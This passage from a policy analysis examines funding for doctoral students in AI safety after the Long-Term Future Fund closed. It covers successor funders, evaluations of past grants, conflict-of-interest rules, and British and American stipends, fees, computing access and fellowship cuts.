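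Evaluators have little financial reason to vet small requests, because they receive 2 per cent of the money that funders direct through them. A $2,000 request for computing would earn an evaluator at most $40, while a $200,000 request from an organisation would earn up to $4,000. The median doctoral grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, $18,510, would earn about $370, which is less than the $500 that five hours of vetting would cost at $100 an hour. Some evaluators will read small applications anyway, out of interest or because they know the field. Lightcone's staff also rate every application before the evaluators see it, but nobody has to investigate a student's proposal in detail.

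Timing was another difficulty, at least in the first round. Applications closed on 23 August, and the platform planned to announce recommendations by 23 October and pay within a month. A student whose doctorate began in early October could not have counted on the money for the first term. One reader complained that waits of two to five months were longer than at other large funders. Habryka replied that later rounds would average about two months, and that he hoped to move to monthly rounds in early 2027, which would cut the wait to two or three weeks.

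For urgent cases, funders can give selected people a budget for direct grants, much like Manifund's regrantors. Suppose a grantor gives a student $10,000 to start a term and the next full round awards the student $25,000. The first $10,000 repays the grantor's budget, and the student receives the other $15,000. If the round awards nothing, the student keeps the $10,000 and the grantor usually has that much less to give. Direct grants were limited in the first round, but Habryka wanted most successful applicants eventually to get at least part of their money within one or two weeks. If that works, it will be the closest replacement for the bridge funding the Long-Term Future Fund used to provide.

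Lightcone Commons had decided the first-round grants by November 2026 and published a report on them. The report is the best place to look for student grants made since the Long-Term Future Fund closed.

### The Transformative AI Fund

EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund on the day the Long-Term Future Fund's closure became public. It had about $1 million of seed money, and EA Funds hoped to raise several times more. Most grants were expected to be under $150,000. The seed money would pay for about twenty grants of $50,000, or six or seven of $150,000. Supporting a doctorate on the terms Ngo received would use about a seventh of it.

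Lowe Lundin runs the fund full-time, with Parikh as an adviser. Lundin had led an AI grantmaking programme at the Astralis Foundation and co-founded a training organisation, and had earlier worked on AI in venture capital. EA Funds was also recruiting a full-time grantmaker to work with him. The Long-Term Future Fund, by contrast, relied on working researchers. A dedicated team should reply more dependably, but it may need outside advice more often to judge a technical thesis.

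The fund's founders believed that the main shortage in AI safety would soon be of organisations able to hire people and spend money well. They pointed out that the field already had many fellowships, courses and grants for training individuals, but much less help for people starting something new. A first grant of $25,000 could decide whether a pilot project went ahead. They expected most of their grants to achieve little and a few to achieve enough to justify the rest.

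In the launch announcement, EA Funds warned that applicants who can't get funding in time may have to take a safer option, such as a PhD or a secure job that might do less good. This is a sensible concern about someone with an idea for a new organisation and an offer of a funded doctorate, but Amon Elders had five doctoral offers and no way to pay for any of them. For a student in that position, a doctorate is less certain than an industry job.

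The emphasis on organisations also leaves open where their senior staff will come from. A new research group needs people who can choose problems and supervise others, and many learn to do this in a doctorate. The fund is right to spend its money elsewhere if universities produce enough such people without help, but money for new organisations won't bring back any good candidates who are lost because they can't pay a year's tuition. Students can still apply, since the fund supports training for researchers, but they compete with founders for a small budget.

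According to its *Effective Altruism Funds* page, Giving What We Can lets donors support the new fund through its platform but does not recommend it, because it has not yet evaluated the fund.

The table compares the smaller funders a doctoral student could have approached in late 2026.

| Funder | What a student could ask for | Sums | Who decides | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center on Long-Term Risk's fund | Tuition, teaching relief or a final year, for work on s-risks | £10,355 to $100,000 for doctoral students | A majority of the managers | Rolling applications at last report, but no 2025 grants by then |
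| Manifund's regrantors | Travel and small research costs, if a regrantor is interested | Half of recent grants about $5,000 or less | One regrantor | Making grants in June |
| AI Risk Mitigation Fund | Support for work on catastrophic risks from AI | None published for its own student grants | Managers' averaged scores | Active, partly through Lightcone Commons |
| Lightcone Commons | Anything a funder or evaluator will support | No fixed range | Funders, usually following evaluators | Rounds planned every three months |
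| Transformative AI Fund | Research training or a new project on AI | Usually $10,000 to $150,000 | A full-time team | Open at any time |

EA Funds promised quarterly reports on the Transformative AI Fund, with representative explanations of what it funded and why. Private grants would appear in the totals but not in the public database. The reports would be a return to something like the Long-Term Future Fund's early openness. EA Funds promised the first one before the end of 2026 and had apparently not published it by early December, so it isn't yet clear whether the fund has supported any doctoral students.

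## What became of the students and what the money changed

A student who does excellent research after receiving a grant might have done the same research anyway. Judging the Long-Term Future Fund's grants therefore means finding out how the students' work turned out and estimating what they would have done without the money. Outsiders have checked the results of only a few grants, and most published estimates of what the money changed come from the managers who awarded it.

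### An outside check on the early grants

The most detailed outside check is Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), which the guest manager Ozzie Gooen had suggested. It covers the rounds of November 2018 and April 2019, so the grantees had had at least two years to produce something. Sempere searched briefly for each of them on Google and two online forums, mostly without contacting anyone. He left out five grants worth $195,000 because of his own possible conflicts of interest, and rated the other 23.

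| Result | Grants | Money | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 | $29,750 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 | $29,450 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 | $26,667 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 | $36,667 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | $47,983 |
| All | 23 | $803,650 | $34,941 |

Sempere called this a success rate of 30 to 40 per cent. He found it disappointing at first, but thought it might be about right for a fund that took risks in the hope of a few large successes. The rate in his table looks somewhat higher. Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48 per cent, did at least as well as expected, and they received 41 per cent of the money. Without the six grants he could not judge, the share of successes is 65 per cent. Those six were the largest on average, so a good deal of the money went to projects that an outsider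 could not easily check. When Sempere followed up some of the missing cases, he found that the grantees had produced work but not published it, or had published it where a quick search missed it.

His ratings measure what people produced more than what it achieved. He rated a $39,000 grant to the video maker Robert Miles as more successful than expected because average views per video had grown from about 20,000 to 107,000. He said the grant's value probably depended on whether the videos led anyone to become a researcher or a donor, which he could not tell.

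The April 2019 round included Alexander Turner's first $30,000 grant and the $10,000 for Orpheus Lummis to prepare for a PhD. Sempere published only two of his individual ratings, and neither was for a student. He showed the full list to some of the managers but otherwise kept it private, because a mistaken verdict could harm someone who had taken a reasonable risk. That reason is especially strong for students, because a public failure could come up in their job interviews.

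Sempere also found that people who had already done the kind of work they proposed were significantly more successful. Turner fits this pattern, since he was already trying open problems. But a funder who relied on it too heavily would favour students who could afford to work unpaid. The study's 23 grants are also too few to show how strong the pattern is, and two years is too short to judge a doctorate. Commenters on the study pointed out that the fund had changed a lot by 2021, so the results may not apply to most of the doctoral grants counted earlier.

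### Progress reports that stayed private

The managers had better evidence than Sempere, because grantees sent them a progress report every six months. One manager explained in the discussion of *Review of past grants*, a critical post on an effective altruism forum, that they used these reports when someone applied again. The post's main example was a $100,000 grant for a video game about AI safety that had not come out after almost two years. The manager who had assessed the application agreed that the grant looked bad in retrospect, but he thought this was the usual result of funding a project at such an early stage, and that a few successes could make up for many failures.

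That defence depends on there being some successes, so someone has to look for them. One commenter wanted the fund to pay an outside evaluator and to say in advance which grants were long shots, so that nobody could excuse a failure by calling it a long shot afterwards. The commenter suggested spending 2 per cent of the grant money, or $60,000 for about three years of grants at $1 million a year. For the 34 doctoral grants, 2 per cent would be about $28,000, enough for eight hours on each grant at $100 an hour. That should be plenty, since most theses and papers are public.

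Another commenter proposed a cheaper method, in which grantees would receive a form quoting their original plans and report how well they had carried them out, with spot checks to discourage false answers. Students hoping for a second grant might still exaggerate their success.

A manager replied that the fund had commissioned some evaluations but was unhappy with the results, and that he wanted to prioritize better ones. When the managers closed the fund in August 2026, they published no evaluation and announced no plan to release the progress reports.

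In the one other independent assessment available to donors, *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023), Giving What We Can recommended the Long-Term Future Fund and allocated it half the budget of a new fund for reducing catastrophic risks. The researchers thought the Long-Term Future Fund had strong applicants and a good basic process for choosing among them, but needed to record its reasoning better and reply faster. They spent about ten working days on each organisation they evaluated, including planning and correspondence. Their published findings cover how the managers chose grants and whether the fund could use more money, but not what the grantees went on to do.

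### What is known about the doctoral students

The fund published no results for any of the 21 doctoral grants counted from January 2022 onwards, and no figure for how many of its students finished. An outsider could start by looking up the theses and current jobs of the 22 people named in the 34 doctoral grants, which would take a few days. It would be too early to judge some of them, because a student who started in autumn 2023 would normally finish between 2026 and 2029.

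The fund's later grants show part of what became of the students. The table combines entries from Bergal and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues for four people whom the fund supported as students and later paid again for something else.

| Recipient | Support as a student | Later grant |
|---|---|---|
| Joel Becker | $42,000 in 2021 to replace teaching pay | $27,248 in October 2022 for five months of work on helping civilisation withstand disasters |
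| Andrei Alexandru | $27,645 in 2021 for master's fees | $11,300 in February 2023 for computing in an interpretability project |
| Marius Hobbhahn | $30,103 in February 2022 for research alongside a PhD | $50,000 in May 2022 to test a way of bringing promising people into AI safety sooner |
| Francis Rhys Ward | $8,655 in 2022 and 2023 towards a PhD | $8,285 in October 2023 for AI safety events in London |

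Alexandru's later grant is the most informative of the four. Evan Hubinger had recommended paying for Alexandru's degree despite the student's limited knowledge of AI safety, and by early 2023 Alexandru was working on it. Hobbhahn's second grant came three months after his first, so it can't have been a reward for finished research. Becker, Hobbhahn and Richard Ngo also became Manifund regrantors, so another organisation trusted their judgement. Students who left the field had little reason to apply again, so nobody can estimate from these cases how many stayed.

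The managers' favourite grants are an even more selective sample. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, Asya Bergal named seven grants that stood out to her, including those to a prediction-market company, a podcast about AI risk and the MATS training programme. None went to a doctoral student, though one went to David Krueger's new laboratory. Zhang and colleagues warned that the grants they highlighted were probably unrepresentative.

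The fund paid Logan Smith and others to work on sparse autoencoders, a technique for finding parts of a language model's internal activity that people can interpret. Linchuan Zhang thought this was some of the most meaningful progress in AI safety in 2023. A senior researcher who read a draft of his account strongly disagreed, because the AI company Anthropic had published similar work at about the same time, with evidence the researcher found much more convincing. If the researcher was right, the field would have learned most of the same things without the grants.

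### Starting sooner

Adam Gleave thought that paying for students' PhDs had most often "merely accelerated their entry into a PhD program" and left their long-term careers unchanged. The reasons managers gave for particular grants support this. Without the money, Amon Elders and Ngo faced a delay, and Toby Bonvoisin faced a delay or perhaps a loan. Neither Bergal nor Gleave claimed that any of the three would have given up on a doctorate.

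The managers' accounts of these cases probably relied mainly on what the applicants told them, and applicants have a reason to make the alternative to a grant sound bad. The managers could have tested these claims by asking every applicant what they would do if refused, then checking a year later what those they rejected had done.

The value of an earlier start depends on when the field needs the research. Suppose a student starts in 2021 instead of 2022 and finishes in 2025 instead of 2026. The extra year adds about 3 per cent to a 30-year career. But if the most important decisions about AI are made in 2030, the student has five years to influence them instead of four, which is 25 per cent more. A manager who expected dangerous AI soon could therefore reasonably pay much more for an early start than one who expected it in the middle of the century.

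The fund could also have checked Gleave's forecast that one student with a top-up had a 25 per cent chance of not moving to more relevant work within three years. The three years ended in spring 2024, and the fund's later payout reports don't mention the result. One result would tell us little about the forecast's accuracy, because either outcome is compatible with a 25 per cent chance. If the managers had made the same forecast for all 34 doctoral grants and it was accurate, about eight or nine students would not have moved to more relevant work.

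The forecast also leaves out what the grant changed. Gleave expected the student to turn to safety because the student had already shown an interest in it, which would have existed without the grant. This is a problem for any funder of students, because the students most likely to do what the funder hopes are usually the ones whose careers the money affects least.

### Students who would have stayed anyway

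Gleave's main reply to this objection was that a top-up could buy extra research hours, but he also argued that a student's record during the doctorate strongly affects which jobs they get later. The effect can last a long time, especially for those who want to become professors. On this view, an extra paper in the third year could decide whether someone runs a laboratory ten years later. This is plausible but harder to check than the number of hours a student works, and Gleave gave no examples.

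A grant can also replace money that someone else would have spent. Caleb Parikh considered this when he assessed a workshop run by the AI company Conjecture. He explained in Bergal and colleagues that organisations with flexible budgets tend to show funders their most attractive project, and can then spend the money they save on something the funder likes less. Partly for this reason and partly because he had doubts about the company, he judged the grant about a quarter as cost-effective as it would otherwise have been.

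The same can happen with a supervisor's budget. If there was an even chance that a professor would have found $20,000 for a student, a $20,000 grant gave the student only $10,000 of extra support on average. The other $10,000 freed the professor's money for other work, possibly unrelated to AI safety. This matters less in a laboratory like Krueger's, where the professor would probably have spent the savings on similar research. It matters most when a strong student works in a rich department on an unrelated subject. In that case, a fund manager could learn a lot by asking the supervisor whether the department would pay.

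### What a comparison would need

The best evidence would come from comparing students who received grants with similar students who didn't. Between May 2023 and March 2024, the fund rejected 513 applications that it had considered in full. Comparing all the rejected applicants with the successful ones would be misleading, because the managers had picked the people they thought were better. An evaluator would need to compare applicants who scored just above the funding bar with those who scored just below it.

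The managers raised the funding threshold from 2.0 to 2.5 in late 2022, which allows another useful comparison. An application that averaged 2.3 would have succeeded in October and failed in December, so of two students who looked equally promising to the managers, only one received the money. If the evaluator followed up many such pairs a few years later, any consistent difference would probably be due to the grant. But FTX collapsed that November, leaving students refused in December with fewer other places to apply, so the comparison would probably exaggerate what a grant achieved in a normal year.

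The small number of doctoral grants is also a problem. Suppose 70 per cent of refused students stayed in AI safety and a grant raised the share to 80 per cent. A study would need about 290 students in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. The fund made only 34 identifiable doctoral grants in three and a half years, and few of those would have been close to the bar. A much larger effect, such as a rise from 50 to 90 per cent, could be detected with about 20 students in each group, but Gleave's comments suggest that an effect that large is unlikely. To get a large enough sample, an evaluator would have to include people who applied for training and career changes, and the result would then be mostly about them.

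The fund published no comparison of this kind. Its successors could prepare for one by asking all applicants, funded or not, for permission to contact them again.

### People the managers knew

Donors also had reason to ask whether managers chose students on merit or because they knew them. In February 2020 Oliver Habryka published a draft policy on conflicts of interest, *Request for Feedback*, adding to the general rules of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Managers would have to stay out of decisions about close family, current partners, and partners they had separated from less than a year earlier. A manager who shared a house with an applicant could still vote, but the fund would disclose the living arrangement if it made the grant. A manager who spent about four hours a month with a close friend who applied could also vote, but would have to tell the other managers. Managers would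 not have to disclose ordinary friendships.

Habryka proposed extra care where the manager had much more power than the applicant, for example because the applicant was short of money or early in their career, as students often are.

Some readers thought the draft was much too lax, and one wanted managers to stay out of decisions about close friends and current collaborators. Habryka replied that often only one or two managers knew enough about a project to judge it, and they were also the most likely to know the applicant. The managers could discuss each grant together for at most about an hour. If the best-informed person withdrew, the others would either reject a good application or approve it on that person's word, with no independent check either way. He preferred to keep the manager's vote and look for more references. A critic answered that managers who withdrew could still share what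 they knew and leave the decision to the others.

Habryka's argument is stronger for an unusual independent project than for a doctorate. A doctoral student has a supervisor, referees and a university that has already assessed them, so another manager could form a reasonable opinion in a few phone calls. The fund would have lost less by having a manager stay out of the vote on a doctoral student. According to the May 2021 report, managers stayed out of the vote on at least three grants.

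Even managers with no formal conflict tended to find applicants through the same networks. A former manager, commenting on Bergal's reflections, had become sceptical of a system that "moved money primarily within existing social circles" with little supervision, and suggested hiring from a wider pool of people who had more time for the job, even if they had less expertise. By 2023, Bergal added, only one manager looked at most applications by default and Bergal often checked the decision, which left fewer people to notice a bias.

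There is some evidence on the other side. Bonvoisin was a stranger to Bergal, and anyone could apply through the fund's open form. But the fund published no figures on how many of the students it funded already knew a manager, or how often strangers' applications succeeded.

Habryka had intended openness to make up for letting managers vote on grants to people they knew. From 2022, the fund described grants in a single line, which left no room to say that a manager and a student were friends or had worked together.

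## What the grants show about gaps in academic funding

The Long-Term Future Fund's grants are good evidence that some students lacked money, but poor evidence of how many did. A student's need appears in the payout reports only if the student had heard of the fund, worked on something its managers cared about and thought the request worth making. The fund also had to approve the application, and its standard for approval changed with the level of donations.

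A count of grants can be a misleading guide to how common a funding problem is. Only two of the 34 doctoral grants clearly replaced teaching pay, yet teaching assistants made up 41 per cent of the roughly 18,700 doctoral students whom 108 university departments supported in 2025, according to *Graduate Support*, which comes from the Computing Research Association's yearly survey. The count may instead overstate how common late offers are. They lay behind several of the fund's grants, perhaps because a funder that could decide within weeks attracted the students whom yearly competitions had missed.

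### Stipends and the cost of living

The Oxford student's £15,000 stipend, which Adam Gleave thought very low in 2021, was ordinary for a doctoral student in Britain. UKRI set its minimum stipend at £15,285 that year and has since raised it to £21,805. UKRI calculates that the minimum was 36 per cent higher in January 2026 than in January 2021, but only 6 per cent higher after inflation.

UKRI now aims to give students at least the take-home pay of a worker on the National Living Wage, the legal minimum for adults. To reach that level, it raised the stipend by 8 per cent in 2025, which it described as the largest real increase since 2003. Campaigners wanted the stipend to match the Real Living Wage, a higher voluntary rate that the Living Wage Foundation calculates. One of them, the physics student Ansh Bhatnagar, told Chemistry World that even the new stipend would be worth almost £1,000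 less than the stipend 22 years earlier.

The voluntary rate rose again in October 2026, to £14.10 an hour and £15.45 in London (Jones 2026, *Increases to Real Living Wage hourly rates*). The table compares the stipend with the take-home pay of someone earning that rate for 37.5 hours a week all year, after income tax and national insurance and with no pension contributions.

| | Real Living Wage, per hour | Yearly take-home pay | UKRI minimum stipend, 2026–27 | Shortfall |
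|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside London | £14.10 | about £23,300 | £21,805 | about £1,500 |
| London | £15.45 | about £25,200 | £23,805 | about £1,400 |

The real gap is a little smaller, because full-time students usually pay no council tax. UKRI was supporting about 26,600 students in 2024–25, and an extra £1,500 for each would cost about £40 million a year, which is more than the Long-Term Future Fund gave out in total over nine years. A private fund can help individual students who have low stipends, but it can't do much to raise stipends in general.

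The gap may also reopen. Minimum wages will rise by 3.9 per cent in April 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Government Plans Minimum Wage Increases* (2026), while the University of Warwick's provisional stipend for 2027–28 is only £25 higher than this year's. UKRI will probably have to raise stipends by much more than that to keep its promise.

The promise also covers only the students UKRI funds, about one in six of those starting a British doctorate. Wonkhe reported that 72 per cent of universities responding to UKRI's consultation before the 2025 rise expected to raise their own stipends to match the National Living Wage. Students' unions in London asked for £2,500 more in late 2025 and got £1,025, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI increases minimum stipends for PhD students*.

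American stipends vary much more. The median teaching assistant in computer science earned about $26,500 for the nine-month academic year in 2025–26, excluding any summer pay. The median was around $40,000 at private universities and $25,000 at public ones, and a quarter of the public departments paid about $18,000 or less.

The best comparison of stipends with living costs is in physics. *Physics Graduate Student Compensation* (Mulvey, 2025) compared twelve-month stipends from 111 departments in 2023–24 with a calculator's estimates of basic local costs. Three quarters of the departments paid first-year teaching assistants less than a student sharing a two-bedroom flat would need, and none paid enough for a student renting a studio. The calculator includes $3,000 to $3,500 for health care, much of it probably for insurance premiums that many students don't pay, so some departments that seemed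 to pay slightly too little may have paid enough.

Low pay is therefore common among doctoral students in general, and the fund's money didn't go where the problem was worst. Most of the American doctoral students whose universities are named in the fund's reports were at private ones, such as Columbia, Stanford and New York University. Among physics students on teaching assistantships, 47 per cent of those at private universities were below Mulvey's shared-flat line, compared with 86 per cent at public ones.

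### Students from abroad

For an international student in Britain, the fee is a much larger problem than the stipend. UKRI pays a university £5,238 towards each student's fee in 2026–27. The University of Warwick's *PGR Stipend & Fee Rates* lists overseas fees of £25,290 or £33,110, depending on the fee band, which leaves a shortfall of about £20,000 to £28,000 in the first year alone.

At Warwick's current and provisional rates, three years of fees and a standard stipend come to about £82,000 for a home student and between £146,000 and £170,000 for an overseas student. But a strong home student has a fair chance of getting public money, and an overseas student may have hardly any, so funding the overseas student can easily make more difference despite the higher cost. That was roughly the case for funding Amon Elders's doctorate.

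A separate cap usually limits international students to 30 per cent of places, though UKRI now tells universities that the exact figure varies between research councils. At the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a uniform 30 per cent cap on the 2024–25 intake would leave about 600 places a year for international students. UKRI counts its own AI training centres separately, in a category with only 148 starts that year.

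The cap has a useful exception for private funders. In a survey that closed in January 2026, EPSRC told its training centres to leave out students who cost the public grant nothing, because the cap doesn't apply to those students. A charity can therefore add an international student to a full programme by paying the whole cost, but if it pays only the difference in fees, the student takes up one of the capped places.

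None of this depends on the subject, so a student from Brazil faces the same bill in chemistry as in AI safety. The problem is different in the United States, where departments usually waive tuition for foreign students and employ them, but national fellowships are closed to them.

### Deadlines that come before offers

Evidence on missed deadlines is the most limited. Official statistics count only the students who start, so they can't show how many people gave up a place because the money came too late. The funders' calendars show how easily people can lose a place this way.

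The US National Science Foundation (NSF) Graduate Research Fellowship, the best-known public award for American doctoral students in science, pays for three years. For fellowships starting in autumn 2027, NSF (2026) set deadlines between 19 and 23 October 2026 and expects to announce the winners in early April. An undergraduate who decides in November to do a doctorate has missed the competition for the following autumn, but can still apply in their first year of graduate study. According to Scientific American, NSF had accepted second-year students for decades but stopped with the 2026 competition. A student whose supervisor leaves in the second year can therefore no longer apply.

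NSF has made the timing worse by publishing its rules late. The science policy reporter Clare Zhang pointed out in *NSF Graduate Research Fellowships Expected to Fall Next Year* (2026) that NSF issued the 2027 call on 25 August, less than 60 days before the deadlines, although its own minimum notice is 90 days.

A late offer can disrupt a student's plans in any subject, and any professor hired as late in the year as David Krueger was at Cambridge would have the same trouble recruiting. These problems may be somewhat more common in a young field such as AI safety, where laboratories are new and people change subject late, but that is a guess from a handful of cases.

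### Computing

GPU shortages like the one at Krueger's laboratory in 2021 were common. In April 2024, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions about the computing power available for their experiments, and published the results in *$100K or 100 Days*. About 60 per cent of respondents were doctoral students. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85 per cent had no budget for renting machines. Two thirds rated their satisfaction with their university's cluster at three out of five or lower. One reported waiting two to three days for a machine, and 41 per cent had no way to run a job across several machines. The researchers recruited people through Twitter, Slack and word of mouth, so those with complaints may have been more likely to respond.

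Newer work gives a similar figure. For *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied papers on large general-purpose models from eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024 and surveyed 229 first authors. The median accepted paper that reported its hardware used four GPUs. Published figures tend to be too low, though. Where the researchers had both the paper and the author's own account, 46 per cent of authors had used more GPUs than they reported, often for experiments they left out. A student who budgets from published figures is therefore likely to underestimate the cost.

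Four GPUs could finish the 800-hour study costed earlier in a little over eight days. A typical student in a typical laboratory can therefore run modest experiments without a grant, and the small computing grants mattered most to people with fewer GPUs or no one to give them access to a cluster. But a median of four doesn't prove that four is enough. Researchers may choose questions they can answer with four GPUs, and most of Khandelwal and colleagues' respondents wanted to run more expensive experiments.

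It is less clear that more hardware would make the research better. Hao and colleagues found only a modest link between the number of GPUs and citations, and a stronger one for total computing power. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) covers 13,921 papers from three language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. A small group of papers reported most of the computing power, but citations and awards were spread much more evenly. Computing power was linked to several citation measures but explained little of the difference in citations between papers. Richer groups also have better-known members and more staff, which may partly explain even these modest links.

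Lack of computing is a problem across machine learning. It becomes a particular problem for AI safety when research concerns the strongest models, because companies build nearly all of them. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that industry produced nearly 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2024, and that the research group Epoch AI identified none from universities. A $10,000 grant cannot solve this problem, because students need the companies to give them access to the models.

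American students have some public alternatives for ordinary experiments. NSF's ACCESS programme allocates time on national computers and approves small requests quickly, and the pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource supported about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years. Universities with the most research activity accounted for 71 per cent of the users of these national computers between 2014 and 2023, so a student at a small college probably needs help to find these programmes. The award that funds ACCESS ends in 2027, and NSF is only now setting up a permanent AI resource, with $35 million for a centre to run it.

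### Teaching, and professors without grants

Teaching takes about 20 hours a week in most American physics departments and falls mainly on new students. According to Mulvey, 56 per cent of first-year physics doctoral students in 2020–21 relied mainly on a teaching assistantship, while 60 per cent of fifth-years had research assistantships. Many students teach for a year or two and then move onto a professor's grant, which explains why 41 per cent of the computing students in CRA's survey were teaching, although only 16 per cent of those who finished a computer science doctorate in 2024 gave teaching as their main support.

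Doctoral students teach at universities across America, and their teaching load is heaviest in subjects where professors have few grants. A computer science student working on AI safety probably teaches less than a mathematics student, but runs into difficulty later, when they need a professor who can pay them. About 60 per cent of the research assistants in CRA's survey were paid from outside grants, which are tied to particular topics.

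Chad DeChant had this difficulty at Columbia. One case doesn't show how common it is, but the conditions that produce such cases have become more common. Allen and Taufer report that NSF's budget held steady in the 2025 financial year, but the agency made about 20 per cent fewer new grants, and the share of proposals it funded fell from 26 to 19 per cent. Research spending in the richest tenth of computing departments rose from at least $28.5 million to at least $45.5 million in a year, but hardly changed in the poorest quarter. Allen and Taufer worry that academics who need grants for promotion will study what funders want.

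AI safety has better access to academic funding than most neglected subjects. By 2026, professors could apply to Schmidt Sciences or the British government's Alignment Project for grants specifically for AI safety research and use them to hire students. The gap is now probably wider for the Long-Term Future Fund's other interests. An economics student researching how long laws last, or a biology student working on unlikely but catastrophic pandemics, still depends on having a supervisor whose grant happens to cover the topic.

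### Public money since 2025

Public funding has become less predictable, which matters to students as much as the amount. The table shows how many new Graduate Research Fellowships NSF has awarded or planned since 2025.

| Year | New fellowships | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1,500 | NSF had planned 2,300, awarded 1,000, and added 500 two months later |
| 2026 | 2,500 to 2,600 | The White House had requested money for about 800 |
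| 2027 | 1,500 planned | Congress may still change the number |

NSF announced 2,500 awards for 2026, while Clare Zhang counted nearly 2,600. Nearly 14,000 people applied, according to NSF (2026), so about 18 per cent succeeded. If the same number applied for 1,500 places, the success rate would be about 11 per cent. A former manager of the programme warned that the low estimate could put people off applying.

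NSF awarded about a third fewer fellowships in 2025 but set aside roughly 50 per cent more money for them in total. Grant Witness (2026), a project that tracks American research grants, found that NSF set aside 2.3 times as much for each fellowship as in earlier years, because it committed all three years of funding at the start instead of one at a time. Committing the money in advance protects the winners from later cuts, and students on one-year private grants would be glad of the same security. But it leaves much less for new students in the years when an agency makes the change.

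The fellowship closes several of the gaps for students who win it. It pays the student $37,000 a year and the university $16,000 in place of tuition, requires no teaching and doesn't tie the student to a professor's grant. Each fellowship is worth $159,000, so a drop of 1,000 fellowships removes $159 million, more than four times what the Long-Term Future Fund awarded in total.

The losses won't fall evenly across fields. NSF lists artificial intelligence as an eligible subfield in all ten of its major fields, from chemistry to the social sciences, and two former programme officers found that the 2025 awards heavily favoured AI, machine learning and quantum research. An American student of AI safety may therefore do better than you would expect from the totals. Epidemiology is ineligible, so a doctorate like Toby Bonvoisin's, on viruses in hospitals, would not qualify even if the student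 were American. The latest rules also exclude research on science education, and NSF's social science directorate no longer takes part, although some social science subjects are still eligible.

Britain, by contrast, has spent more per student on fewer students. Between 2015–16 and 2024–25, UKRI's yearly spending on doctoral students rose by 32 per cent in cash terms, from £353 million to £466 million, while the number of new students fell by 22 per cent. The number fell partly because partners contributed less as universities' finances tightened. UKRI expects costs per student to keep rising and has budgeted to keep the number of new students at about the 2024–25 level.

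Better stipends and more places, which students' advocates usually want, therefore compete for the same money. UKRI spent about £17,500 per supported student in 2024–25, so adding £1,500 to each stipend without a larger budget would mean supporting about 8 per cent fewer students, or some 2,100.

### Did the grants repair something, or subsidise it?

On the most favourable reading, small grants make up for a real failure of universities. This reading fits best where a rule, rather than a judgement about the student, blocked funding. Bonvoisin had a place and lacked money for only seven months, which a university that wanted him could have covered. At $18,000 a case, $200,000 a year would cover 11 such gaps. The sums are small for a large university, but no one there has the job of spending them quickly, which suggests the failure is mostly organisational. Universities could copy this part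 of the fund's work more easily than any other.

This reading is weaker for stipend top-ups, because low stipends aren't a matter of timing, and universities and governments know about them. Critics have a stronger case here that private grants subsidise what universities and states ought to pay. The University and College Union, which represents university staff in Britain, wants universities to treat doctoral students as staff. On that view, a charity that pays for a top-up is making up for an employer's low wages. Top-ups also reach only students whose topics interest a donor, so two people in the same office, doing the same sort of work, may have incomes that differ by $20,000 a year.

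The Long-Term Future Fund's 34 grants in three and a half years, spread across several countries, could not have persuaded any university to keep its stipends down, and refusing them would not have raised anyone's pay. The objection would be fair against a much larger programme, especially one that paid most of the students in a department. Gleave's defence of top-ups, that they bought research hours at a good price, also doesn't depend on who ought to pay.

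A version of the objection applies even to a small fund. Gleave's preference for laboratories at about 20 leading universities may well be the best way to get good research, but it also sends money to departments that already have the most grants, the best computers and usually the highest stipends. A funder who wanted to repair academic funding would look first at public universities, but the Long-Term Future Fund clearly wanted the best AI safety research, which might not mean starting there.

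### Whether money is still the scarce thing

The newest interpretation, that organisations are becoming scarcer than money, makes the other two less important. EA Funds bases it partly on Nan Ransohoff's estimate that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what donors intend to give, with much of it initially meant for making the arrival of advanced AI go well. Even 0.1 per cent of the lower figure, or $37 million, would exceed the Long-Term Future Fund's total giving over nine years.

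That is a forecast of what people intend to give, and EA Funds was using it to raise money. It is also little help in judging whether a particular student can get $8,000. EA Funds makes the same point about new organisations, whose first grants are often smaller than large funders will make. Doctoral students often ask for even less, so they can lack funding even when the field has plenty of money.

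The argument that supervisors are scarce is a more serious objection to doctoral funding. If too few professors could supervise AI safety research, extra scholarships would mostly affect which students got the existing places. Gleave had already wondered in the Long-Term Future Fund's May 2021 report whether supervision would stay scarce. He mentioned the supply of new supervisors and his impression, which he called far from rigorous, that growth in the number of doctoral candidates was beginning to slow.

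The fund's grants to Elders and Krueger that year don't fit a simple shortage of supervisors, since in both cases a willing supervisor was waiting for funds. But a funder was bound to see cases like these, because students who have money but no supervisor have no reason to apply for a grant, and neither do professors who already supervise as many students as they can.

Supervision also depends on money. A professor who can't pay a student usually can't take one, and in the United States the professor has to win the money first. Allen and Taufer describe academics working as budget planners and project managers on top of their research, and universities don't recover the cost of proposals that fail. Because only 19 per cent of proposals succeed, professors have to write more of them, which leaves less time for students. The apparent shortage of supervisors may partly be due to how hard grants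 are to get.

Funders could find out whether money or supervision is the main limit by asking professors who work on AI safety how many more students they would take next year if someone else paid. If most would take several, scholarships and quick small grants are still useful. If most already have as many as they can supervise, a funder would do better to help new professors start laboratories, as the Long-Term Future Fund did with Krueger, and to pay for staff who can share the supervision. The answer has probably changed since 2021, and it may differ between machine-learning departments, which have received safety money, and biology or economics departments, which have received much less.
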